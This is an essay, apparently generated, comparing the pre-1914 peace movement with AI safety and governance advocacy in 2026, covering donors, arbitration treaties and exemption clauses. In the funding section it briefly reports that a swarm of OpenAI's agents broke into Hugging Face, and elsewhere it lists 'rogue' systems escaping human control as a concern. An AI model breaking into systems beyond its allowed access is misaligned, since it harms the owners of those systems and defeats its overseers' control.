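# What the peace movement before 1914 can teach AI safety and governance advocates

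## The two movements being compared

The peace movement before the First World War was an international network of societies, congresses, foundations, lawyers and members of parliament that worked from about 1889 to 1914 to prevent war between states. Its members wanted governments to take their disputes to judges instead of settling them with armies. They had money and good connections, and by 1910 even an American president was giving speeches supporting their program. Their work had no visible effect on the crisis of the summer of 1914.

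AI safety advocates are the people and organizations working to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence through research, policy work or campaigning. Like the peace workers of 1910, they get much of their funding from rich donors and believe that competing powers are drifting toward a disaster that none of them wants. Judging whether the two groups are alike in less obvious ways requires some knowledge of both.

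### The peace movement, 1889 to 1914

Europeans had been forming peace societies since the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815, and the movement became more organized in 1889. *Pacifism* (Patterson, 2014) dates two annual gatherings to that year: the Universal Peace Congresses, which drew peace activists from many countries, and a conference of lawmakers from several European parliaments that soon took the name Inter-Parliamentary Union. Frédéric Passy, a French deputy, and William Randal Cremer, an English labor organizer and member of parliament, founded the Union, according to a history by the German peace group DFG-VK Bonn-Rhein-Sieg. Delegates to the third Universal Peace Congress, in Rome in 1891, decided to create a permanent office for the societies, the International Peace Bureau, which opened in Bern, Switzerland. It linked the national societies and helped them organize their congresses,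 and the Nobel Foundation's page on the *Permanent International Peace Bureau* gives that work as the reason for its 1910 peace prize. The lawmakers had their own office in Bern by 1892, under the Swiss politician Charles Albert Gobat, according to the Union's history.

Bertha von Suttner, the Austrian baroness internationally famous for her novel *Die Waffen nieder!* ("Lay Down Your Arms!"), thought of the congresses and the parliamentary conferences as two chambers of one "peace parliament", but politicians did not. About one in five members of the Austrian lower house joined the Union, which kept to the least controversial parts of the peace program. Suttner's own Austrian Peace Society also criticized armaments and the army, and Laqua (2014), in *Pacifism in Fin-de-Siècle Austria*, found only one deputy who stayed consistently active in it. Ernst von Plener, who headed the Austrian delegation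 to the Union, called the Universal Peace Congresses "foolish".

The American wing of the peace movement grew late but quickly. In *An Interpretation of the American Peace Movement, 1898-1914*, Patterson counts more than forty-five new peace societies in the decade before the war. They included three with endowments: the Church Peace Union, the Boston textbook publisher Edwin Ginn's World Peace Foundation, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie set up with $10 million in 1910. The cause was already respectable by 1907, when a National Arbitration and Peace Congress in New York drew more than 40,000 spectators, according to The Wilson Quarterly (1987). Its 1,253 delegates included eight cabinet members, four Supreme Court justices, forty bishops and twenty-seven millionaires.

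Patterson cites a survey from early 1914 that counted 190 peace societies in Europe, some with thousands of members, publishing twenty-three periodicals in ten languages. The count overstates the movement's strength, because many societies were small and their strength varied a great deal from country to country. Margaret MacMillan writes in *The War That Ended Peace* (2013), in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Peace Partisans* (2015), that the German movement never had more than about 10,000 members, mostly from the lower middle classes, and that the churches generally denounced it. In Britain, by contrast, eminent professors, leading businessmen and aristocrats joined.

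Patterson's profile of thirty-six American leaders gives a fair idea of who ran the movement there. Thirty had college degrees, nearly two-thirds had a professional qualification in law, education or religion, and all were Protestant. Almost three-quarters lived in one of six big metropolitan areas. Their average age in 1909 was between fifty-four and fifty-five, older than the leaders of domestic reform movements at the time. The movement in Vienna also attracted educated people, and a quarter of the subscribers to one Austrian Peace Society booklet held a doctorate. Suttner did not mind if eminent members did nothing, because she thought their names alone helped by making the cause look respectable.

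The movement's central proposal was arbitration, in which judges accepted by both states settle a dispute with a binding decision. It had a good precedent in 1872, when an arbitral commission awarded the United States $15.5 million for the losses that British-backed Confederate raiding ships had caused in the Civil War. Britain had earlier refused to arbitrate this quarrel because it involved national honor. At the Hague Peace Conferences of 1899 and 1907, governments agreed on procedures for arbitration and created a Permanent Court of Arbitration, which was really a list of judges whom states could call on if they wished. Many arbitration treaties of the period contained a vital-interests clause, which let a state refuse arbitration where its honor, independence or vital interests were at stake.

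The members disagreed about what to build beyond arbitration. The lawyers around Elihu Root, a former secretary of war and of state who became the Carnegie Endowment's first president, wanted a world court with permanent judges. They distrusted arbitration because arbitrators tended to split the difference. Others wanted a world federation with its own legislature, and some also wanted a small international police force. Nearly all of them believed in internationalism, the idea that law, institutions and contacts across borders can restrain states. While Europe stayed at peace, they didn't have to find out how much their disagreements mattered.

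A more serious division was over war itself. The word "pacifism" was new, and Laqua explains that it then meant a general commitment to peace and arbitration, which still allowed for a war of self-defense. Absolute pacifists, who rejected every war, were a minority, strongest among Quakers and the other historic peace churches. Patterson finds few of them in the American leadership besides three Quakers. The majority were patriots who hoped never to have to fight. Their position was easy to defend in peacetime, but it gave them no way to resist a government that said it was under attack.

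Socialists opposed war through a separate organization, the Second International. This federation of socialist and labor parties also dates from 1889. *Gränslösa rörelser för fred 1889–1914* (Egefur, 2020), a Swedish comparison of the two movements, shows that by the end of the period they shared most of their peaceful, long-term methods, including compulsory arbitration. They differed over how to influence governments. The liberals of the Peace Bureau hoped to persuade rulers with facts about the damage a great war would do, while the socialists thought that only mass action would frighten governments out of war. The two movements barely cooperated. In this report, "peace movement" means the liberal one, and the socialists serve as a contrast.

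The peace movement ended within days. As the armies mobilized at the end of July 1914, its leaders appealed to the heads of government, who ignored them. Once fighting started, Belgian and French activists blamed Germany, German activists accepted their own government's claim of self-defense, and the British movement split over whether to go to war for Belgium. The Carnegie Endowment soon stopped funding the peace societies. The American groups survived, but most either avoided the question of neutrality or were too divided to influence President Woodrow Wilson.

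### AI safety and governance advocacy in late 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI safety advocates fear that a frontier model, acting on its own or in the wrong hands, will do harm too great to recover from. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* lists the field's main concerns: biological weapons, cyberwarfare, attacks on physical and financial infrastructure, the manipulation of people, and "rogue" systems that escape human control. The worst case is human extinction. Critics find some of these dangers speculative. A neighboring community, usually called AI ethics, focuses on issues such as discrimination, transparency and inequality. The two communities overlap more than their quarrels suggest.

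The field is now roughly as old as the organized peace movement was in 1914. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. The institute turned to countering the risks in 2005, after its staff concluded that such a system might kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford brought the subject into academia, and later recruits came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity and careers by evidence and calculation. Campos and Schiff repeat a criticism that the result is a "near-monoculture". The same criticism might be made of the New York Peace Society, where several of the leading men had been at Yale together.

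Technical researchers are the oldest camp. They work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want, as well as robustness (reliable behavior in unfamiliar conditions), security, and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). They mainly want these problems solved, so they ask for people and money to work on them.

Policy institutes work on AI governance, meaning the laws, agreements, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. They ask for measures such as binding regulation, independent audits, transparency rules and export controls. They already have some international agreements to build on. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the United States, China and other countries agreed in general terms on the need to reduce the risks of frontier AI. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China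 AI arms race?* also lists the G7's voluntary code of conduct of 2023 and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI of 2024, the first legally binding international agreement on AI.

Many other advocates take jobs inside the AI companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this, along with jobs in government and at think tanks, an "inside game". An inside strategy seeks change through access to officials and companies, while an outside strategy seeks it through public pressure on them. Advocates who work at the companies in effect ask their own employers to put safety research and caution ahead of a faster launch, so outsiders see little of the argument.

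The peace movement had nothing quite like them. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became the company's first backer. Campos and Schiff treat the tension between building powerful AI and making it safe as a structural problem for the whole field. The nearest case before 1914 is probably Alfred Nobel, who patented a smokeless gunpowder and then, partly under Suttner's influence, endowed the peace prize. But Nobel was a donor, and the peace societies did not staff his factories.

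Campaigners for a pause or a ban follow the outside strategy. PauseAI and Stop AI are the best-known protest groups. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to go further than a pause. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building an AI that could wipe out humanity. Others demand a pause partly as leverage. The essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that a pause should be a serious option even if governments finally choose something else, because clever policy within current political limits would be far too weak. Some campaigners also try to recruit people with more immediate worries. An organizer at the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer, for *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that social and economic grievances are what people feel now,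 and that feeling them does not stop anyone from believing in the larger danger.

A treaty like Miotti's would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Without it, the treaty runs into a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it later. Governments may also insist on a national-security exemption, which keeps military or security uses outside a law or treaty. This exemption is similar to the vital-interests clause and raises the same worry, that the rules will cover everything except the cases people fear most.

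It is hard to say how many people this adds up to. There is no count for late 2026 comparable to the 190 societies of 1914, and anyone making one would have to decide whether to include a company engineer who spends half the week on safety. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (June 2025) argued that there was no movement among the general public holding AI to account. Campaigners have been busy since, but the field is still mostly professional. Campos and Schiff call it an elite-led project, in contrast to the mass movements over climate change or animal welfare.

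In 1900, anyone could study the long record of past wars to see how they had begun. But some of the harms that worry AI safety advocates have never happened, so, as Campos and Schiff point out, the field gets little useful feedback about which of its strategies work.

### Who has made the comparison before

People looking for a precedent for AI usually choose one more recent than 1914. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) describes the nuclear order of the Cold War, with its test limits, inspection arrangements and arms-control treaties, as imperfect but remarkably successful. The Asia Research Institute notes the growing popularity of a "CERN model", named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. Campos and Schiff think the field most resembles the open-source internet community or the nuclear safety community. These comparisons are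 flattering on the whole, since they are with efforts that worked at least in part.

Recent writing draws on the years before 1914 only piecemeal. The Yale historian Odd Arne Westad argues in *The Coming Storm* that today's world looks "quite a bit" like the world of that time because great powers are trying to dominate their neighborhoods and nationalism is rising, according to the review *Blundering to Armageddon* (2026). His comparison is between states. Carnegie appears in articles about the new AI fortunes. Fortune (2026) measures today's billionaires against his rule that a rich man should give his money away while alive, and the Stanford Social Innovation Review puts a picture of a Carnegie library above an article on the hundreds of billions of dollars that AI wealth might add to charity. Both present him as a builder of libraries. The peace movement's most famous book, Norman Angell's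 *The Great Illusion*, is remembered largely through a misquotation. The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* objects that people remember Angell for saying war had become impossible, when he had said it was irrational.

No one seems to have published a full, part-by-part comparison of the peace movement and AI safety advocacy as movements. The evidence has to come from historians who were not thinking about AI and from observers of AI who were not thinking about Suttner or Root, so connecting the two is a matter of judgment.

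### Three charges

Historians and critics have found plenty wrong with the peace movement. Three of their complaints could plausibly apply to AI safety advocates as well.

The most common criticism of the peace movement is that it put too much faith in argument. Patterson writes that the American leaders relied too much on human rationality and moral education, and paid too little attention to national self-interest and power. Egefur describes endless discussions in the Peace Bureau's circles about the design of future courts, as if everyone would accept the scheme once the details were right. People in AI safety, a field that produces many papers and policy proposals, should find this criticism somewhat uncomfortable.

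The charge that peace advocates neglected decision-makers is more awkward, because the Americans among them dined with cabinet members. The charge is that the advocates knew many important people but too few of those who made the decisions of July 1914. Those decisions were not made in Washington, and in Vienna the peace societies had faced a foreign minister, Alois von Aehrenthal, who regarded both them and the Inter-Parliamentary Union as a challenge to the existing order.

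Finally, the peace reformers' cooperation broke down under crisis. In Patterson's account, most of them were internationalist in their thinking but also solid nationalists, and for twenty-five years they could be both. AI researchers and officials in rival countries and companies now sign joint statements and attend each other's conferences. Nobody yet knows whether those ties would hold if one side believed the other was about to win.

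## How rich donors paid for both movements and what their money favoured

For most of its history, the peace movement was poor. Its societies relied on subscriptions and small gifts, and many never had much more. In the last few years before the war, a handful of rich Americans gave the movement more money than its organizers had ever handled. AI safety found rich donors earlier in its history, and it now expects much more money from people who own shares in AI companies. In both movements, some of the money came from making the thing the movement feared, so it matters what the donors got in return.

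### Carnegie's deed and the trustees' choices

In December 1910 Andrew Carnegie gave a board of trustees $10 million in bonds that paid 5% a year. His letter to them, which served as the deed of the Carnegie Endowment, asked them to use the income, by whatever methods they chose, to hasten the end of war, "the foulest blot upon our civilization". Once the civilized nations had given up war, as they had already given up dueling and slavery, he told the trustees to find the "next most degrading remaining evil" and work on that, and so on from century to century.

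This clause is reasonable, because anyone who sets up a permanent trust has to think about what happens when its purpose runs out, and most large foundations have a similar provision. The real gap is that Carnegie gave no instructions for a general war that the trustees had failed to prevent, so they had to work out for themselves what a peace endowment should do during one.

The deed left so much open that the grants depended on the men Carnegie picked. Under Elihu Root, they set up three divisions. James Brown Scott, an international lawyer, ran the law division, which published treaties and arbitral awards and supported the study of international law. The economist John Bates Clark ran economics and history, and in 1911 he brought scholars from several countries to Bern to plan research on the causes and costs of war. Nicholas Murray Butler, the president of Columbia University, ran the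 division of "intercourse and education", which paid for eminent men to travel abroad, subsidized peace societies in America and Europe, and sent a commission to investigate the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913.

Carnegie's other large peace gifts were $1.5 million for the Peace Palace at The Hague, which opened in 1913 as the home of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, and $2 million for the Church Peace Union in early 1914.

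Edwin Ginn gave a smaller sum, which he had made publishing textbooks. He promised his World Peace Foundation $50,000 a year while he lived and about $1 million at his death, which came in January 1914. He had already published cheap editions of peace classics, and the foundation continued in the same way, with pamphlets, lecturers and work in schools and colleges. As one might expect of a textbook publisher, Ginn thought people had to learn to want peace, and he may have been right.

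Alfred Nobel's prize worked differently, because it paid people for work they had already done. In his will of 1895 he asked for an annual award to whoever had done most for fraternity between nations, for reducing standing armies and for holding peace congresses. The money could rescue an underfunded organizer, and the International Peace Bureau was glad of its share, but nobody could plan a campaign around the chance of winning. The committee in Norway gave the early prizes to congress organizers such as Frédéric Passy and Bertha von Suttner, and also to international lawyers. It chose the whole Institute of International Law in 1904 and Theodore Roosevelt, who strongly supported big navies, in 1906.

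The Carnegie Endowment had no division for organizing workers, opposing naval budgets, or acting in a crisis. I think most historians would agree that the money mostly followed the American movement toward law and research rather than pushing it there.

Carnegie's trustees were paying for what people like themselves already wanted to do. The lawyers had founded the American Society of International Law in 1906, with Root as its president, four years before the endowment existed. C. Roland Marchand, in *The American Peace Movement and Social Reform, 1898–1918* (1972), describes how lawyers and businessmen joined the movement in these years and brought their own ideas of what was practical. His account is consistent with Patterson's profile of the leaders, many of whom were professional men in their fifties.

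The money did make the smaller groups more dependent on one donor. The American Peace Society, founded in 1828, moved its office from Boston to Washington in 1911 and came to rely on the endowment's subsidy. An organization that relies on one donor has to care what that donor's trustees think of it, and when the endowment's trustees lost interest in peace societies during the war, the societies had no comparable donor to turn to.

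### Where AI safety money comes from

The best-known funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched it in 2011, and their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away. It gave over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

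Those totals cover every cause. Coefficient has set aside $1 billion of its 2026 money for grants recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health. That leaves about $1 billion at most for AI, farm animals and everything else.

In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The following July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyze the breach. Alexander Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that regulators might later hire the people who work there. Carnegie's trustees probably came closest to this when they paid for the Balkan commission. Its members also arrived after the damage was done, but none of the governments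 involved had asked them to come.

Much larger sums sit in the AI companies themselves. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025. *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026) points out that this is more than the endowment of the Gates Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation has made "AI resilience" one of its main areas, and it hired a Coefficient grantmaker to lead its work on using AI against disease.

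Anthropic announced its own fund in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5% of its shares if stockholders approve, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Forecasts at the time put the 5% at $100 billion. Anthropic went public on November 19 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At that valuation, the 5% is worth about $75 billion. The seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Anthropic says these commitments and its matching of staff donations will together direct about a fifth of its shares to public benefit. That is roughly $300 billion at the November valuation.

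Very little of this money is for AI safety yet. Anthropic keeps its safety research inside the company and names help for workers who lose out to AI as an example of what the fund might support. Its staff also have their own interests. Fortune (2026) reports that one campaign aimed at AI company employees raised $2.3 million for farm animals, and that donors claimed the first $250,000 of matching money in under two days.

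The often-repeated figure of $40 billion a year should be treated with the same care. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI share sales would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger assumed that the donors would spend 10% of this each year, which gave him "$40-ish billion" for all causes together. He compared it to four or five Gates Foundations, but it would be only about 6% of the $617.2 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. When Berger spoke, neither company had listed its shares, and he said he had "basically no idea" how much would come to Coefficient, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will decide for themselves.

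Outside critics have tried to add up AI safety funding. According to Fortune (2025), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, documented hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a moratorium on advanced AI. She traced much of their funding to a few donors close to effective altruism, among them Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, and she put the total at more than $1 billion. In her October 2026 map, the total is nearly $3 billion. Any such total depends on which groups and years it includes, so the difference between the two is not a measure of one year's growth.

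The Bull Moose Project's report estimates that a network centered on Coefficient has already spent $5.9 billion, a total that must include a lot of spending that has nothing to do with AI. Coefficient has given away only $7 billion in its whole history, and it is one of the world's larger funders of global health. The report's own figure for candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organizations combined is $611 million, about a tenth of the total. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's coverage of the report deceptive, and these numbers give good reason for suspicion.

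### The price of a battleship

Carnegie's $10 million endowment earned 5%, or $500,000 a year. HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made older ones obsolete, cost about £1.8 million, or roughly $8.7 million at the exchange rate of the time. The whole endowment would have bought one such ship, and Britain's 1909 naval program alone provided for eight large warships. Between its founding and July 1914, the endowment earned about $1.8 million in total, a fifth of the cost of *Dreadnought*.

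Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) put corporate investment in AI worldwide at about $252 billion in 2024, and investment has grown since. That is some $250 for every dollar Coefficient gave to all causes in 2025. Far from all of Coefficient's money went to AI safety, so the ratio of corporate investment to safety grants must be much higher, even after adding the other safety donors.

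These sums are not directly comparable, because a good law or a well-timed report may cost very little and redirect billions. But the gap is too large for donors to hope to outspend the other side. Grants on this scale can only work by changing what governments and companies do with their own money, so donors need some idea of who will change course and why. Carnegie's trustees had a fairly clear answer, that statesmen would come to accept law, but little evidence for it.

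The AI donors could get closer than Carnegie did. If Berger's $40 billion a year arrived and a tenth of it went to AI safety, the field would get $4 billion a year, or more than 1.5% of that 2024 investment figure. But the share is a guess, and Carnegie is a discouraging precedent. He called war the foulest blot on civilization, but of the about $350 million he had given away by his death, only $13.5 million, less than 4%, went to his peace endowment, the Peace Palace and the Church Peace Union.

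### Armor plate and AI shares

Carnegie and Nobel both earned some of the money they gave to the cause of peace by selling military goods. Carnegie's steel company began making armor plate for the United States Navy in 1890, and a few years later the government fined it for supplying faulty plates. Nobel's explosives were used mostly in mines and tunnels, but he also developed military powder, and in 1894 he bought Bofors, a Swedish ironworks that made guns.

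But the money had lost most of its connection to the arms trade by the time it reached the peace movement. Carnegie sold his company to the United States Steel Corporation in 1901 and took his payment in bonds, which paid a fixed sum regardless of how many battleships navies ordered. Nobel's will told his executors to invest his estate in safe securities. Neither the endowment's trustees nor the Nobel committee stood to gain much from an arms race.

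There is also little sign that selling armor plate had made Carnegie timid. He published attacks on the annexation of the Philippines and the growth of the navy. The endowment's caution came from its trustees, above all Root, who as secretary of war had overseen the fighting in the Philippines that Carnegie opposed. A donor can end up with a cautious organization without censoring anyone, just by choosing respectable people to run it.

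Carnegie's wealth certainly gave him access to political leaders, including Roosevelt and the Kaiser. Its effect on the peace movement's independence is harder to judge. Carnegie's endowment was about as independent as an institution can be, because it had its own income and no members to please, but the societies that depended on its grants gave up some of their independence.

The opposite is true of the AI fortunes. Anthropic's fund holds shares in the company and can get more as the company grows. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value. A slowdown in frontier AI would therefore cut the assets of some of the donors best placed to pay for safety work. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies being scrutinised.

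Grantmakers have the same worry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on Chen's draft cited a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that older donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz also have a lot of money invested in AI. Another commenter wondered whether such a fall would matter, since funding may be worth much less if AI has stalled. That is a fair reply for a donor whose only concern is increasingly powerful systems, but a nonprofit would still have salaries to pay, and the models already in use would still need monitoring.

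*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack article, examines conflicts of interest at SaferAI, which rates AI companies on how they manage risk. SaferAI's primary funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. The article accepts that three downgrades suggest the ratings are not simply friendly. But it complains that a medical institute would have to disclose similar ties, while nobody requires this in AI safety.

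The best evidence of whether the money has bought caution is what the donors ask for. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. In explaining the second half of that gift, Anthropic (2026) called for governments to verify companies' safety claims, fine offenders and have a way to slow or block the release of dangerous models. These rules would burden Anthropic, and when it announced the first donation, it argued that good governance means more scrutiny of companies like itself. But it also wants tighter export controls on chips, to preserve the American lead, and it does not ask for a halt to building more powerful systems. A campaigner for a pause would say that a frontier company can accept such a program, and it could likewise be said that governments before 1914 could accept arbitration treaties.

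People paid by an AI company don't all think as its leaders do. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who favored state AI safety laws, and to groups supporting him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was on the other side of that race. Redwood's investigation of OpenAI relied on a grant from a fortune made at Facebook, which is better than taking OpenAI's money. Berger insists that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", although Smith describes it as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and a likely main channel for the new AI money.

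The legal form of a gift also affects how much control the donor keeps and how much it must disclose. Carnegie handed his bonds to trustees and could not take them back, whereas Anthropic's fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. A private foundation must by law spend part of its assets each year and make its tax filings public, but a company of this kind doesn't have to do either. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that under this structure "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities.

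*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) notes that the OpenAI Foundation can appoint OpenAI's board. Carnegie's trustees never had that power over the armor makers. The foundation could in principle use it to make OpenAI more careful. That might do more good than any grant, but it would also put the foundation's own $130 billion at risk.

### The money on the other side

The peace movement had well-funded opponents. The German Navy League was founded in 1898 with backing from the arms manufacturer Krupp. By 1914 the League and its affiliated associations had about a million members, roughly a hundred times as many as the German peace societies. Krupp's money helped a cause that many Germans already supported.

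The AI industry's political money has faced a less friendly public. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, it went mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counts $250 million from the cryptocurrency and AI industries, $170 million of it from crypto. The remainder, about $80 million from AI, is close to the $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats that Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

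This sum covers two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave $40 million to the affiliated nonprofit, on terms that forbid using the money to influence elections.

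Their biggest fight was over Bores, who ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) uses election filings and gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network got much for its money.

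After that, the networks avoided close races. Sledge found that, as of late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The risks they did take tended to go badly. Two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

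Other donors had already pulled back. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that Meta recovered $25 million of the $65 million it had set aside for the midterms. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has a little over $20 million, about forty times what Carnegie's trustees could spend in a year, without adjusting for inflation.

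## Treaties and courts that left out the gravest disputes

The peace movement's lawyers could point to more than 120 bilateral arbitration treaties that governments signed between 1900 and 1914, according to *William Howard Taft and the Taft Arbitration Treaties* (Noyes, 2011). The wording of the treaties shows that states were not giving up the right to fight each other, though someone reading the list in 1913 might have concluded that they gradually were.

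### The Anglo-French agreement of 1903

Britain and France signed a short arbitration agreement in London on October 14, 1903, and others copied it. The United States, for example, based the arbitration treaties it negotiated in 1904 and 1905 on this text.

In Article I of the *Agreement between the United Kingdom and France* (UK Treaty Series, 1903), the two governments promised to send legal disputes, and disputes about the meaning of a treaty, to the Permanent Court of Arbitration at The Hague if diplomacy had failed to settle them. The same sentence excluded any dispute that affected the vital interests, independence or honor of the two countries, or the interests of third parties. Article II required a special agreement for each case, setting out the exact question, the arbitrators' powers and the timetable. Article III limited the treaty to five years. The two governments renewed it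 in 1908 and again in 1913, the year before the war, by an exchange of notes (UK Treaty Series, 1913).

The agreement gave nobody the job of deciding whether a dispute touched a country's vital interests, so each government decided for itself. A government that didn't want to invoke its honor could instead fail to agree on the terms of the special agreement, which had no deadline. Nothing in the text stopped either side from moving ships or troops in the meantime.

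The Spectator's *Lord Lansdowne has signed an agreement with the French Government* described the agreement as apparently "a restricted one", but also as a mark of friendliness, and suggested that most of the existing disputes between the two countries could go to The Hague under it. That was a fair reading in 1903, when neither government wanted to fight the other.

### French flags at Muscat

A case soon arose under the agreement. French officials had given some subjects of the Sultan of Muscat, in what is now Oman, papers allowing them to fly the French flag on their dhows, the local sailing vessels. The owners claimed that the flag also exempted them and their families from the Sultan's jurisdiction. Britain and France had promised each other in 1862 to respect the Sultan's independence, and they disagreed about whether the flags broke that promise. The flag also protected vessels from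 being searched, on a coast where slave traders still operated.

In October 1904 Britain and France signed the special agreement that Article II required. Under the text in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreements between the United Kingdom and France* (1905), each government had to name one arbitrator who was not its own citizen. If the two arbitrators did not choose an umpire within a month, the King of Italy would choose one. Each side then had three months to submit its case, three more to answer the other's, and another month for final arguments. The tribunal would meet within two weeks after that and decide within thirty days.

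Britain named Melville Fuller, the chief justice of the United States, and France named A. F. de Savornin Lohman, a former Dutch minister. They could not agree on an umpire, so the king chose Heinrich Lammasch, a law professor from Vienna. The award in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Muscat Dhows Case* (1905) gave each side something. France had been free to grant its flag until January 2, 1892, when an international act against the slave trade became binding on it. After that date, it could grant the flag only to owners it had treated as under its protection before 1863. Vessels entitled to the flag could not be searched in Muscat's waters, but their owners and crews remained under the Sultan's authority, and nobody could transfer the flag to another person or boat.

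The process took just under ten months from the special agreement to the award, and both governments got an answer they could accept. The case also shows that the exceptions were flexible. Their general arbitration agreement excluded disputes that concerned third parties, and this one was about the Sultan's authority over his own subjects. Britain and France went ahead anyway because both wanted the matter settled.

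### The same clause on the upper Nile

Britain and France had their gravest recent quarrel five years before they signed their agreement. In September 1898 an Anglo-Egyptian force under Herbert Kitchener reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile in Sudan, and found a small French expedition already there, flying its flag. Britain demanded that the French leave, and for some weeks the two countries seemed close to war.

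If the agreement had already existed, the quarrel would have met that condition, because diplomacy was failing. It was arguably a legal dispute too, over whether the land belonged to Egypt, which had once ruled it, or to France, which had occupied it after the Egyptians lost it. But British governments considered control of the Nile essential to their position in Egypt, and the French government feared the humiliation of hauling down its flag. Either could sincerely have invoked the vital-interests clause. Egypt was also a third party to the dispute. The case would have gone no further, and the two governments would again have been left to compare their naval strength. France had the weaker navy and withdrew in November.

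Arbitration could also deal with serious disputes. In October 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for torpedo boats, and killed fishermen. The case plainly involved national honor. France suggested a commission of inquiry under the Hague rules, and Britain and Russia accepted. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's summary describes a panel of admirals from five navies, with authority to establish the facts and assign blame. Russia eventually paid compensation. Neither government had been obliged to submit, but Russia was already fighting Japan, and Britain didn't particularly want a war.

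Governments could therefore still settle a dangerous dispute despite the vital-interests clause, but the treaty didn't oblige an unwilling government to do so.

### What the Hague conferences built

In 1899, delegates from twenty-six states met at The Hague at the invitation of Tsar Nicholas II, who had proposed limits on armaments. According to the passages of Carlton Hayes's history that Econlib quotes, the delegates generally agreed that no court should have jurisdiction over a nation's "vital interest" or "honor", and argued only about whether to make arbitration compulsory for other disputes.

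Germany would not accept even that. Count Münster, who led its delegation, regarded a permanent court as "troublesome professors interfering with diplomacy" (quoted in Quataert 2014, *International Law and the Laws of War*). After the Germans threatened to stop negotiating, the conference compromised on the voluntary court with its list of judges. It also set out rules for mediation and commissions of inquiry, and states could exclude disputes involving their honor or vital interests from the inquiries as well.

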